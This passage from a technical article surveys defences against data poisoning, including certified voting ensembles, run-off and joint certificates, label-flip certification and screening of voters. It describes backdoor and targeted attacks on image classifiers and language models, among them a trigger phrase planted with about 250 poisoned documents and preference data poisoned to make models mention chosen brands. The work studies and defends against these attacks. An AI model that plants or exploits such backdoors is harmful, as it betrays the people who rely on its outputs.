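The certificate can't simply use the wider gap, because the attacker has other options. The attacker could remove "shirt" in the first round by lifting two other classes above it. Switching one voter from "shirt" to "coat" and another from "shirt" to "pullover" leaves "shirt" with five votes, "coat" with six and "pullover" with five, and "shirt" loses the tie for second place. The attacker could also lift a third class into the second round and have it beat "shirt" there.

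Rezaei and colleagues calculate the minimum number of poisoned samples each route requires. They use a 1v1 certificate for one class overtaking another and a 2v1 certificate for two classes overtaking a third at the same time. To win, a third class has to overtake the runner-up in the first round and the winner in the second, so that route requires at least as many poisoned samples as the harder of the two steps. The route that requires the fewest determines the final certificate. If "shirt" beats the other classes head to head by as much as it beats "coat", the easiest route in the example requires poisoning two voters. The run-off therefore survives one poisoned voter, whereas the ordinary vote survives none.

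The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50. The first row is Finite Aggregation, whose training sets overlap by design. The last two rows use separate parts, and each voter averages several models trained on the same part with different random seeds.

| Method | Models trained | 5 poisoned samples | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
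| Finite Aggregation with a run-off | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Separate parts, 16 models per voter, with a run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| Separate parts, 32 models per voter, with a run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

The largest gain over Finite Aggregation is 27.68 points, in the last column, but most of it comes from averaging. With the same averaged models, the run-off added at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. Rezaei and colleagues report that it added at most about five points across all their tests.

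The 27-point figure also needs caution. Going from 16 to 32 models per voter raised certified accuracy against 20 samples by 20 points here, but accuracy changed by less than half a point in the three other settings where this number was doubled.

The run-off's main advantage is that it needs no extra training. With 250 separate parts, training took about three hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation. With 50 parts, the run-off certified more images against 15 or more poisoned samples than Finite Aggregation did with 32 times the training. The run-off slightly lowers accuracy when there is no attack, because it also counts votes from models that scored some other class highest.

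The certificate requires only that each poisoned sample affect no more than one model, so the same calculation works when each source trains one model. But Rezaei and colleagues tested the run-off on hashed data, where nearly every model had training examples of every class. A model trained on data from a retailer that sells no coats will give "coat" a low score even for photographs it cannot classify confidently. Suppose 20 models classify a photograph of a coat, and seven choose "coat", five choose "shirt" and eight choose other classes. If six of those eight had no coats in their training data, they could all choose "shirt" in the run-off, and "shirt" would win by 11 to nine even if the other two chose "coat". Anyone with skewed sources should therefore check the run-off's accuracy for each class before relying on its certificates.

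### Certifying many predictions together

A joint certificate assumes that the attacker poisons the same sources for all photographs. Suppose five models, A to E, vote on whether each of three photographs shows a coat. The majority consists of A, B and C on the first photograph, C, D and E on the second, and A, B and D on the third. Each prediction has a gap of one vote, so none can be certified on its own against even one poisoned model. But no model belongs to all three majorities, so one poisoned model can change at most two of the predictions.

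Chen and colleagues turn this into a general calculation. For a given set S of poisoned voters, a prediction is certain to survive if the winner leads every rival by more than |S| votes among the voters outside S. Chen and colleagues look for the set S that leaves the fewest surviving predictions.

With ten retailers and two poisoned ones, a builder can try all 45 possible pairs. With 20 retailers and four poisoned ones, there are 4,845 possible sets, which a computer can still check easily. For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are yes-or-no choices. Solving it exactly can take too long, so they split the test images into batches and add up the worst damage to each. This lets the attacker choose different voters for each batch, so the total can overstate the damage but not understate it. With batches of one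 image, the method is the same as certifying each prediction separately.

The table compares the two kinds of certified accuracy for voters trained on separate hashed parts. Electricity is a two-class dataset of numerical records.

| Dataset | Voters | Poisoned samples | Certified accuracy, each input separately | Certified accuracy, inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20 | 1 | 76.81% | 77.01% |
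| Electricity | 20 | 5 | 73.62% | 74.58% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 86.35% | 87.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 82.46% | 83.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.64% | 61.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 47.05% | 51.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 30.08% | 33.38% |

The gain is at most about four points in these tests. It may be larger for skewed sources, because the retailers that recognise coats are not the ones that recognise sandals, and corrupting one group leaves the other intact. Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

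A joint certificate gives the number of predictions that will survive, but not which ones. It is useful to a retailer who cares about overall accuracy, but not to one who fears a targeted attack on three particular catalogue photographs, since the predictions for those photographs could be among the ones that change.

### Counting the labels needed to change a voter

The vote-gap certificate assumes that an attacker who changes any of a voter's training data controls its vote. That is reasonable if the attacker controls a retailer, but pessimistic if the attacker can only change a few labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many false labels are needed to switch each voter's prediction to each other class. They then find the smallest total number of false labels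 that would change the joint prediction.

Suppose nine models vote six to three for "shirt" over "coat". To change the prediction, an attacker has to switch two "shirt" votes to "coat". If the two easiest models to switch require 40 and 55 false labels, and every other way of changing the prediction requires more than 95 in total, the prediction survives 94 false labels. The ordinary certificate would cover only one, because it is calculated as if a single false label were enough to switch a model.

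Calculating how much poisoning it takes to change one model's prediction is difficult for ordinary neural networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the known result that an extremely wide network behaves like a method that compares the new input with each training example. If training keeps the influence of individual examples small enough, every example has the same weight. The prediction then depends on a sum in which each label contributes according to how similar its example is to the new input.

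With two classes, the best attack is to flip the labels with the largest contributions first. Suppose a positive score means "coat", and five labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and −2, for a total of 12. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 2, and flipping the second lowers it to −6, so the prediction survives one false label but not two. With more classes, finding exactly how many labels must be flipped to switch the prediction to a particular class can take too long, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits, which are nearly equal in their tests.

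On CIFAR-10, half of the correct predictions survive 219 false labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, half survive 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The ordinary certificate can't exceed five false labels with ten parts, however strongly the voters agree. As the parts get smaller, many of the voters can each be changed by a single false label, so the two certificates converge.

These results suggest that some models can get strong certificates without many parts. The networks in these comparisons had strong regularisation, a training setting that limits how closely a model fits its labels. With weak regularisation, more parts helped. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 voters also reached a median of 392 false labels, higher than either CIFAR-10 figure, even though they took the median over all test images and not just the correctly classified ones. The 2026 comparison therefore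 shows that ten parts can beat 1,000 with the same type of model, but it doesn't show that they beat the best earlier ensemble.

In some tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than any ensemble. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, its certified accuracy was still close to 80% at an attack size that reduced the best ensemble's to zero. On CIFAR-10, a single model had some certified accuracy against 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set, while the ordinary certificate for a vote of 1,000 models can't guarantee a prediction against more than 500.

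Voting by source is still needed, because this method assumes that the images are clean and that the attacker changes only a limited number of labels. A bad retailer can change all its labels, replace its photographs or submit any model. The results are also exact only for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, they are an approximation that improves with width, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined their method with looser certificates for ordinary networks.

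For a group of retailers, the method would be most useful against errors from a shared labelling company. If the company labels photographs for all nine retailers in the example, its errors can affect all nine votes, so the vote-gap certificate offers no protection. A certificate for 94 false labels would still hold if the company had corrupted no more than 94 labels in total, however they were spread among the retailers.

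### Inputs that carry a trigger

A certificate applies only to the exact input the models voted on. This matters for backdoors, because a certificate for a photograph does not cover the same photograph with a white square added in the corner.

Suppose nine of ten models vote "T-shirt" for an ordinary photograph and one votes "shirt". The gap is 8, so the prediction survives three poisoned retailers. After someone covers part of the garment with a large white square, five models vote "T-shirt", three vote "trousers" and two vote "shirt". The gap is now 2, and the certificate no longer covers even one poisoned retailer. Some of the votes may have been lost to backdoors, and others because the square made models trained on clean data misclassify the garment. The certificate for the original photograph rules out neither cause, because it covers only changes to the training data.

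An ensemble in use can handle triggers by calculating the certificate for each photograph as it arrives, with any trigger already in place. Chaudhari and colleagues' proof covers any input, so the builder doesn't need to know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like. If nine models still vote "T-shirt" for the photograph with the square and one votes "trousers", ten models trained on clean data would also have predicted "T-shirt", as long as no more than three retailers are poisoned.

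Testing before launch is harder because certified accuracy on ordinary test photographs doesn't cover photographs with a trigger. The builder has to add possible triggers to the test set and count the votes again. A small square in the corner may hardly affect the models trained on clean data, while a large sticker or an unusual colour filter may change many of their votes. The builder can't try every trigger an attacker might choose, so the figures apply only to the triggers tested.

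## Testing the ensemble with targeted and backdoor attacks

A certificate gives the most harm that a given number of poisoned retailers could do to one prediction. Real attacks usually do less, and the certificate doesn't show how much worse off the retailers would be without a vote. To find out, a builder can poison some of the retailers' data and count how many predictions change.

### Designing the test

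The obvious baseline for the majority vote is a single model trained on all the retailers' data together, including the same poisoned data. If an attack also fails against this pooled model, its failure against the vote is not evidence that voting helps.

The number of poisoned retailers should start at zero to provide a baseline for the attack success rate, which researchers usually define as the share of target photographs that receive the attacker's class. A shirt that the unpoisoned ensemble already labels "coat" counts as a success for an attacker who wants "coat". If the unpoisoned ensemble assigns the attacker's class to 15 of 100 targets and the poisoned ensemble assigns it to 21, the attack success rate is 21%, but the attack added only six of those errors.

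Testing an ensemble with more poisoned retailers requires little extra training. Each of the ten retailers trains one model on its clean data and another on the same data with poison added. The builder can then test all 1,024 combinations of clean and poisoned retailers by swapping votes, whereas a pooled model must be retrained for every combination. Testing different combinations matters when the retailers' data are skewed, because poisoning a retailer that sells coats changes a correct vote on coats to a wrong one, while poisoning a shoe shop only changes which wrong label its model votes for.

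The builder should report accuracy on ordinary photographs beside every attack success rate, because retailers would notice an attack that ruins ordinary predictions. The targets should include photographs that are easy for the models to classify and ones that are hard, with separate results for each. The builder should also test many targets, because even if an attack fails on all of 100 randomly chosen targets, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

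The builder can calculate from the vote counts, without training any poisoned models, what a worst-case adversary would achieve by corrupting the most useful voters for each target. A measured success rate far below the worst case may only mean that the builder's attack was weak. A rate above it suggests an error in the code, or poison that has reached more voters than the builder assumed, for example through a shared labelling company.

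### Results on digits and clothing

Chaudhari and colleagues ran most of these tests on SafeNet in 2022. In the simplest test, 20 owners held images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and the models had to tell the two digits apart. The trigger was a single white pixel in the top left corner. Each poisoned owner added 100 images of a 1 with this pixel, labelled "7", to its clean data. It kept the clean data because SafeNet's accuracy check would probably reject a model trained only on poisoned data.

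With one poisoned owner, the pooled model classified all 100 test images that carried the pixel as "7". The majority vote classified none of them as "7", even with nine poisoned owners. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99% for both. If the pixel doesn't affect the 11 models trained on clean data, they outvote nine poisoned ones, but a tenth poisoned owner would produce a tie.

For the targeted attack, the attacker trained a separate model and used it to rank test images by how confidently it classified them. The attacker then chose 100 images from the top or the bottom of the ranking and added them to the training data, labeled with the class the model had ranked second. With one poisoned owner, the attack succeeded on 98% of the high-confidence targets in the pooled model, while the vote withstood the attack on these targets even with many poisoned owners. On the low-confidence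 targets, the attack with one poisoned owner succeeded on 94% against the pooled model and 21% against the vote.

These targeted attacks were less stealthy than the backdoor. The pooled model's ordinary accuracy fell by about ten points with the high-confidence targets and five with the low-confidence ones, which anyone monitoring it would notice. The model was a logistic regression, which only adds up weighted pixel values, so it probably couldn't learn to misread 100 typical digits without misreading others like them.

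The table gives the results for all ten digits and for clothing, where the models were neural networks with three hidden layers. In each test, one owner's data were poisoned.

| | Ten digits, 20 owners: pooled model | Ten digits, 20 owners: vote | Clothing, ten owners: pooled model | Clothing, ten owners: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| Success on high-confidence targets | 83% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
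| Success on low-confidence targets | 90% | 10% | 100% | 32% |
| Ordinary accuracy in the backdoor test | 89.14% | 88.68% | 84.07% | 84.36% |

The backdoor in the clothing test was meant to make models label T-shirts as trousers. Honest models rarely confuse the two, so the attacker started with hardly any votes. The backdoor in the ten-digit test was meant to make models label 4s as 9s, which look much more alike, and this may be why it succeeded 4% of the time. A retailer should therefore also test backdoors between similar classes, such as "shirt" and "coat".

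The vote on 1s and 7s did about as well against the worst-case adversary as against the real attacks. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that their attacks were as strong as the worst case. That is plausible for this task, because when nearly all honest models agree, it hardly matters which owners the attacker picks. On the ten-digit task, the worst-case success rate was at most 50% with nine of 20 owners poisoned. On the clothing task, the vote withstood the backdoor, the high-confidence attack and an attack on randomly chosen targets with up to four of ten owners poisoned, but the low-confidence attack was more successful. All these tests used a moderate skew of α = 10, and attacks succeed more often as α falls.

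### Why uncertain targets are the weak point

One poisoned owner among 20 can't cause a 21% error rate by itself. Assuming that all 20 models passed the accuracy check, the wrong digit needs ten votes to tie the vote between 1 and 7, and the attacker supplies one. At least nine of the 19 honest models must therefore have chosen the wrong digit on every successful target.

The 21% is an upper limit on the share of predictions that the attack changed. Where 11 or more of the 19 models were wrong, the vote would have failed without an attack, so the poison could have changed the result only where nine or ten were wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence targets lead to errors even without poisoning. The same caution applies to the 32% on clothing.

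An image that one model classifies with low confidence tends to split the votes of a group of models, because each model's prediction on an ambiguous image depends on the particular examples it was trained on. The attacker could therefore find weak targets without access to the honest models. A builder can find them more easily by sorting test images by vote gap. In SafeNet's CIFAR-10 test with ten owners, a single poisoned owner might overturn the correct prediction on about 11% of images.

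One remedy is to give no answer when the vote gap is two or less and pass the photograph to a person. One poisoned retailer can change the gap by at most two, so it can't turn a correct majority for "shirt" into an accepted answer of "coat". It can still narrow a gap of three or four to two or less, which leaves people with more photographs to check.

### Choosing between a backdoor and a targeted attack

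A backdoor attacker doesn't choose targets in advance, so photographs with the trigger will mostly have vote gaps like those of ordinary photographs. In the CIFAR-10 test, if the trigger doesn't affect honest models, a backdoor in one of ten models could change at most about 11% of all predictions from right to wrong. To change most predictions, the attacker would need backdoors in more models.

A targeted attacker who controls the same single vote can choose only photographs from that 11%, and could in principle succeed on almost all of them. This attack affects far fewer photographs than a backdoor in a pooled model, but voting does little to protect the ones it affects.

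This advantage depends on the attacker being free to choose which garments to target. An attacker who wants any ten garments misfiled can pick the most ambiguous ones, but one who wants to hide a rival's new coat must accept whatever vote gap the coat's photograph has. If nine honest models recognise the coat, one poisoned model cannot change the result. The retailers can also make ambiguous garments harder to find by returning only the winning class to users, since an attacker could use published vote counts to identify the narrow gaps.

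An attacker can combine the two attacks by planting a backdoor in one model and putting the trigger only on photographs that look ambiguous. A test that adds the trigger to randomly chosen photographs would underestimate this attack, so the builder should also report how often the backdoor succeeds at each vote gap.

### One attacker and one shared model

One attacker can do much more against the single shared model used in federated learning. In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 sources that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The server picked ten sources at random each round. The attacker controlled one source for 50 rounds, so that source would be picked about five times on average.

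To design its trigger, the attacker made several copies of the current shared model and trained each briefly on a different part of its own data at a different learning rate, to imitate how other sources might change the model. It adjusted the trigger until the copies assigned the attacker's chosen class to images that carried it, then trained on such images. When the server averaged the sources' changes in the ordinary way, the backdoor worked on 100% of test images at α = 0.9 and 99.99% at α = 0.1. At α = 0.9, the attack changed average accuracy on images without the trigger by only 0.1 percentage points.

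Some defences reduced the attack's success rate. Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours instead of averaging all of them, held it to 43% at α = 0.9 and 47% at α = 0.1. For most of the other defences tested, it stayed above 90%. Older attacks were less reliable with one source. For example, A3FL's success rate fell from 99% at α = 0.9 to 17% at α = 0.1.

If the same 100 sources each trained their own model and voted, the attacker would control one vote and could change a prediction only where the winning class was ahead by two votes or fewer. However, each model would be less accurate because its source has only about 500 images. The contrast is therefore strongest when every source can train a reasonably good model alone.

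Published attack success rates need checking. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a common test bench for federated backdoors and found mistakes in the code of several earlier attacks. Most of the code added the trigger after preprocessing, although a real attacker can alter only the original image. A3FL's code allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Another attack used the same data to train and test the backdoor.

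In Dao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with ten attackers among 100 sources and α = 0.5, a fixed square patch succeeded 58% of the time against ordinary averaging. Two attacks with optimised triggers succeeded 97% and 100% of the time. These results support the claim that optimised triggers are powerful, but they don't confirm that one attacker is enough.

They also found that, even before any poisoning, an optimised trigger could make the shared model give the attacker's class on up to 60% of test images. Such a trigger works partly because it contains patterns that a clean model already associates with the class. Honest voters could therefore give the attacker's class too, and limiting the attacker to one vote would not prevent this. The triggers of Qin and colleagues may carry the same risk, since the attacker optimises them to work on several differently trained models at once.

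The run with zero poisoned retailers should therefore include photographs with the trigger. If four of ten unpoisoned models already classify these photographs as trousers, the attacker needs far fewer poisoned models than a test with a white square would suggest.

### How many poisoned documents a vote can absorb

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model trained on a large amount of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random word fragments. A successful backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

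At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

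This is bad for a single large model but fairly good for a vote. If each voter needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, however small its training set, controlling 11 of 20 voters takes 11 times as many documents as controlling one. If an attacker instead had to poison a fixed share of each model's training data, dividing the data among 20 voters would make the attack easier. Each voter would need only 1/20 of the poisoned documents needed for one model trained on everything, so controlling 11 voters would take 11/20 as many.

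The table applies this to an ensemble of 20 voters in which the honest voters always agree. The lower figure in each range was too few for one model in the experiments, and the upper figure was enough.

| Where the voters' documents come from | Poisoned documents the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|
| One model trained on everything, without a vote | 100 to 250 |
| 20 hashed parts, if the attacker can choose the part | 1,100 to 2,750 |
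| 20 hashed parts, if the documents land at random | About 2,000 to 5,000 |
| 20 separate private collections | 100 to 250 in each of 11 collections |
| 20 collections copied from the same public pages | 100 to 250 |

The vote-gap certificate would guarantee these predictions against only nine poisoned documents. This kind of backdoor appears to need over 100 times as many to change them, but that doesn't justify a stronger guarantee, because another attack might need fewer documents per voter.

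In the last row, the vote gives no protection because the same 250 documents can plant the same backdoor in all 20 models.

Dividing the training text leaves each voter with only enough for a much smaller model. The largest training set in the experiments had 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), which suits a model of 13 billion parameters by the rule Souly and colleagues used. Split among 20 voters, it would give each one 13 billion tokens, suitable for a model of 650 million parameters. That is close to the smallest size they tested, so the estimate of 100 to 250 documents should still apply, but few builders would replace the larger model with 20 models of that size.

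Starting from one pretrained model and dividing only the fine-tuning data is more practical, but poison in the pretraining text would then reach every voter.

### Twenty language models voting on each token

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) tested this arrangement in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split a preference dataset into 20 parts, where each example pairs two responses and trains the model to prefer one of them. They then fine-tuned one voter on each part, starting each time from the same pretrained model. At each step of a response, every voter predicts the next token, the ensemble adds the most common prediction to the text, and all the voters continue from there.

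The attack altered about 10% of the preference data so that the preferred responses mentioned a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. Ghitu and Wicker measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the subject than a clean model did.

The experiments covered three pretrained models and four subjects at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens). The vote lowered attack success in all 24 cases. The table shows the averages over models and subjects, and the case in which the single model did worst.

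| | Single model | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average at temperature 0.25 | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| Average at temperature 0.8 | 24.6% | 1.8% |
| Worst case for the single model (OLMo-1B, Tesla, temperature 0.8) | 48.9% | 5.7% |

It is less clear why the vote helped. The attack spread its poison over the whole dataset, so each of the 20 parts probably contained about 10% poison and no voter was clean. The usual explanation, that clean voters outnumber poisoned ones, therefore doesn't apply.

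Shorter training may explain part of the result, because each voter may have learned the backdoor less well than the single model did. Each voter trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, to keep the total amount of training equal. At 80 response pairs per step, the batch size for two of the three models, a voter saw about 2,000 poisoned pairs, counting repeats, and the single model saw about 40,000. A builder could check this explanation by measuring attack success for one voter alone.

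Voting can also suppress behaviour that every model shows only some of the time. Suppose each of 20 voters has a 40% chance of proposing "Tesla" at a given point, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of at least 11 propose it is about 13%. Voting would not help against a backdoor that made most voters propose it nearly every time.

The certificates in the same work cover much smaller attacks. With 20 voters, they can guarantee a token against at most nine changed training examples, while a tenth of the preference data is thousands of examples. The certificates therefore don't guarantee the fall in attack success, which is an experimental result.

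Ghitu and Wicker calculate two kinds of certificate. A stability certificate guarantees that the attacker can't change a token, and is the ordinary vote-gap certificate applied to tokens. A validity certificate guarantees that the attacker can't make the ensemble produce one particular harmful token. Suppose 11 voters propose "cannot", seven propose "can" and two propose "will". Switching two votes from "cannot" to "can" produces a tie, so the token is stable against only one changed example. The attacker has to switch five votes to make "will" tie for first place, so the ensemble can't produce "will" if at most four examples change.

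The voters base each token on the text before it, so changing one token can alter all later ones. A certificate for a passage is therefore only as strong as that of its weakest token. On average, the ordinary vote certified the first six tokens of a response against one changed example, and half a token or less against nine. Validity held for longer, about 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example and eight or nine tokens against nine. It is therefore more realistic to guarantee that a model won't produce a specific harmful phrase than that its response won't change.

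The strongest certificates came from a narrower task, in which a model chose among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples among 500 voters. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble choose another tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on one graphics card, because the 500 models ran one after another.

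Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers among the open problems. As with photographs, anyone building an ensemble has to count the votes again for prompts that contain the trigger.

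## Screening models before they vote

A builder can also screen the models, which means trying to remove poisoned ones before the vote. The usual methods flag models that are inaccurate or unusual. A model from an honest retailer with a narrow stock can be both, so screening may remove it too.

### SafeNet's accuracy check

In SafeNet, each of the m owners sets aside n labelled examples, and the servers combine them into a validation set of mn examples. The servers score every model on this set in encrypted form, and only models with accuracy above a threshold φ are kept in the ensemble. Chaudhari and colleagues want the check to remove poisoned models and models from owners with "non-representative data".

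Poisoned owners contribute to the validation set too, so t of them supply tn bad examples. Lemma 5 of the SafeNet paper calculates how large the set must be for honest models to pass anyway. In the worst case, an honest model gets every poisoned example "wrong". To reach an accuracy of φ, it can then make at most (1 − φ)mn − tn errors on the (m − t)n honest examples. If it errs on each with probability p, it makes μ = (m − t)np errors on average. The allowed number is 1 + δ times that average, where

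δ = ((1 − φ)m − t) / ((m − t)p) − 1.

If δ is positive, the Chernoff bound limits the chance of too many errors to exp(−δ²μ/(2 + δ)). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability ε and solving for the size of the set gives

mn ≥ (2 + δ) m ln(1/ε) / (δ²(m − t)p).

One example in the paper has ten owners of clothing images, two of them poisoned, and φ = 0.3. The check alone would allow clean models an error rate of up to (7 − 2)/8, or 0.625, but the majority vote's limit of 0.375 is stricter. At p = 0.375, δ is 2/3, and with ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 92 examples, so ten from each owner are enough. In the experiment with these settings, the check removed no clean models.

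The lemma is stated for all honest models, but its proof covers only one. To guarantee with 99% probability that all eight pass, the builder has to divide ε by eight, which raises the requirement to 134 examples. This hardly matters in practice, because the Chernoff bound greatly overestimates the chance of rejecting one of these models. With 100 examples, the binomial formula gives a chance below one in 100,000.

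### Backdoored models pass

The accuracy check can't reveal a backdoor if no validation photograph carries the trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a study of backdoors in federated learning, treats normal accuracy on clean data as a requirement for the attacker. A targeted attack on three catalogue photographs also passes the check, since those three are unlikely to be in the validation set.

A poisoned model can pass the check without being accurate. Two poisoned retailers supply 20 of the 100 validation photographs and can label them to match their own models' predictions. Each of their models needs only 11 correct answers on the other 80 photographs to score above 30%, and random guessing would get about eight right. The check therefore mainly removes models that are close to useless, for example because training failed.

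### Honest specialists fail

Suppose a shop sells only coats and pullovers. Its model can't recognise the other eight classes, so it scores at most 20% on a balanced validation set, even if it never confuses a coat with a pullover. At φ = 0.3 it loses its vote. Lemma 5 doesn't cover it, because its error rate of at least 80% is above the lemma's limit of 62.5%.

To pass a 30% accuracy threshold, a model that is right 90% of the time on the classes it was trained on needs training data from at least four of the ten. It needs five if two poisoned retailers have spoiled a fifth of the validation set. If each of the ten retailers sold only two classes, no models would be left to vote. In SafeNet's test at α = 0.1, the models averaged 17% accuracy on the validation set, so the same threshold would probably have removed most of them.

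### How removing specialists changes the vote

Suppose five of the ten retailers sell everything, three are honest outerwear shops that sell only coats and pullovers, and two are poisoned. The table shows three votes in which the poisoned models support the wrong class.

| Photograph | All ten models vote | Without the three outerwear shops |
|---|---|---|
| A coat that four of the five general retailers recognise | Coat 7, shirt 3 | Coat 4, shirt 3 |
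| A coat that three of the five recognise | Coat 6, shirt 4 | Shirt 4, coat 3 |
| A sandal that all five recognise and the outerwear shops call a coat | Sandal 5, coat 5 | Sandal 5, coat 2 |

Removing the three outerwear shops narrows the gap on coats by three votes, which makes the prediction in the second row wrong. It also breaks the tie on the sandal in favour of the right answer, because those shops could only vote for a wrong one. Overall accuracy can therefore rise while accuracy on coats falls.

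The poisoned share of the voters rises from 20% to 29% in all three rows. In general, removing h honest voters raises this share from t/m to t/(m − h). With three poisoned retailers among ten, removing four honest ones by mistake gives the attacker half the votes.

The check can also let a poisoned retailer affect more than one vote. It can mislabel its ten validation photographs so that every honest model is marked wrong on them. A model that is right on 32% of honestly labelled photographs then scores about 29% and loses its vote. If three honest models are that close to the threshold, one poisoned retailer can remove all three and still cast its own vote. The vote-gap certificate assumes that each source affects one vote, so it holds only if poisoned validation photographs can't change which honest models pass. Using validation photographs from a trusted outsider would avoid the problem.

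### Lower thresholds and scores for each class

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. At φ = 0.1, with two of ten retailers poisoned, Lemma 5 allows an error rate of up to 87.5%. An outerwear model that is right on 90% of coats and pullovers and on nothing else has an error rate of 82%, which is within this limit. But 82% is so close to the limit that the formula requires about 3,200 validation photographs instead of 92. Lowering the threshold sacrifices little protection, because poisoned models could easily pass the higher one.

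Alternatively, the builder can score each model only on the classes its retailer sells. The outerwear model would then score 90% and a model that always answers "coat" would score 50%, but a backdoored model would still pass. These scores are less precise, because a balanced set of 100 photographs has only ten coats. They are also easier to manipulate, because a poisoned retailer may supply a third of the bag photographs but only a tenth of the whole set.

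### Testing the data before training

Retailers could instead test each other's data before anyone trains a model. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this without revealing the data. Each organisation first commits to its dataset, so it can't adjust the data once it learns which tests the others want. It then proves statistics such as a mean or a histogram to the others using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The organisations can compare their statistics with each other's or with a public distribution. For two banks with 41,188 marketing records each, a full set of tests took 29 seconds.

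Chang and colleagues measured how much tampering such tests detect by changing a growing share of the values in a simulated dataset by one unit each. The χ² test, which compares histograms, detected the change when about 5% of the values had been altered. Tests of the mean detected it at about 10%, and a test of the variance at about 13%. A backdoor may require altering a smaller share of the data. The attackers in SafeNet used 100 poisoned images, which would be 2% of a collection of 5,000.

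Label skew makes a test of the class mix even less useful. For a retailer with 5,000 photographs and a class mix drawn at α = 10, the χ² statistic against an even mix averages about 4,100, far above the cutoff of 16.9 at the usual 5% level. Adding 100 poisoned photographs labelled "trousers" to an even collection raises the statistic to only about 18. A threshold loose enough to accept honest retailers with moderate skew would therefore miss the backdoor. The tests seem more useful for checking before training whether enough retailers have coats.

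Chang and colleagues claim no formal guarantee against poisoning and acknowledge that poisoned datasets can be "practically indistinguishable from the honest ones". They also let participants choose the tests. Because each result reveals whether the data passed, a competitor could discover a confidential average by testing one value after another. *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a theoretical way to limit such leaks by letting a server learn only which of two sets of distributions the data fit.

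Voting by source has a further weakness, because a retailer that trains its own model could pass the tests with one dataset and train on another. HOLMES guards against this in encrypted joint training by checking that the tested data are the same data that enter training.

### Detecting unusual models

Other detectors, mostly in federated learning, compare the models themselves. Multi-Krum, for example, extends Krum by averaging several of the models closest to their neighbours. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) show in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* that attackers who know this rule can design harmful models that still pass.

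Honest models trained on unusual data also end up far from the others. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) warns that this makes malicious participants harder to distinguish from "biased honest ones". *Defending the Edge* (2025), which proposes another detector, also lists mistaking honest differences for malice as one of the main design problems.

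In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by training image classifiers with 20 participants, four of whom planted backdoors, at α = 0.5. Their detector, also called FedSurrogate, groups models by the layers in which they differ most. It then compares the suspect models with the shared model's average change over several rounds and readmits those that appear benign.

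The table gives their results for an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10, with five earlier detectors for comparison. The last two columns apply these rates to an ensemble of 20 models in which the poisoned ones all vote for the same wrong class.

| Detector | Poisoned models caught | Honest models rejected | Voters left on average | Honest models that must join the wrong side for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
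| None | 0% | 0% | 16 honest, 4 poisoned | 6 |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 14.5 honest | 7.3 |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 10.9 honest | 5.4 |
| FLShield | 12.5% | 9.3% | 14.5 honest, 3.5 poisoned | 5.5 |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 9.6 honest, 2.7 poisoned | 3.4 |
| FedGrad | 100% | 71.5% | 4.6 honest | 2.3 |
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% | 2 honest | 1 |

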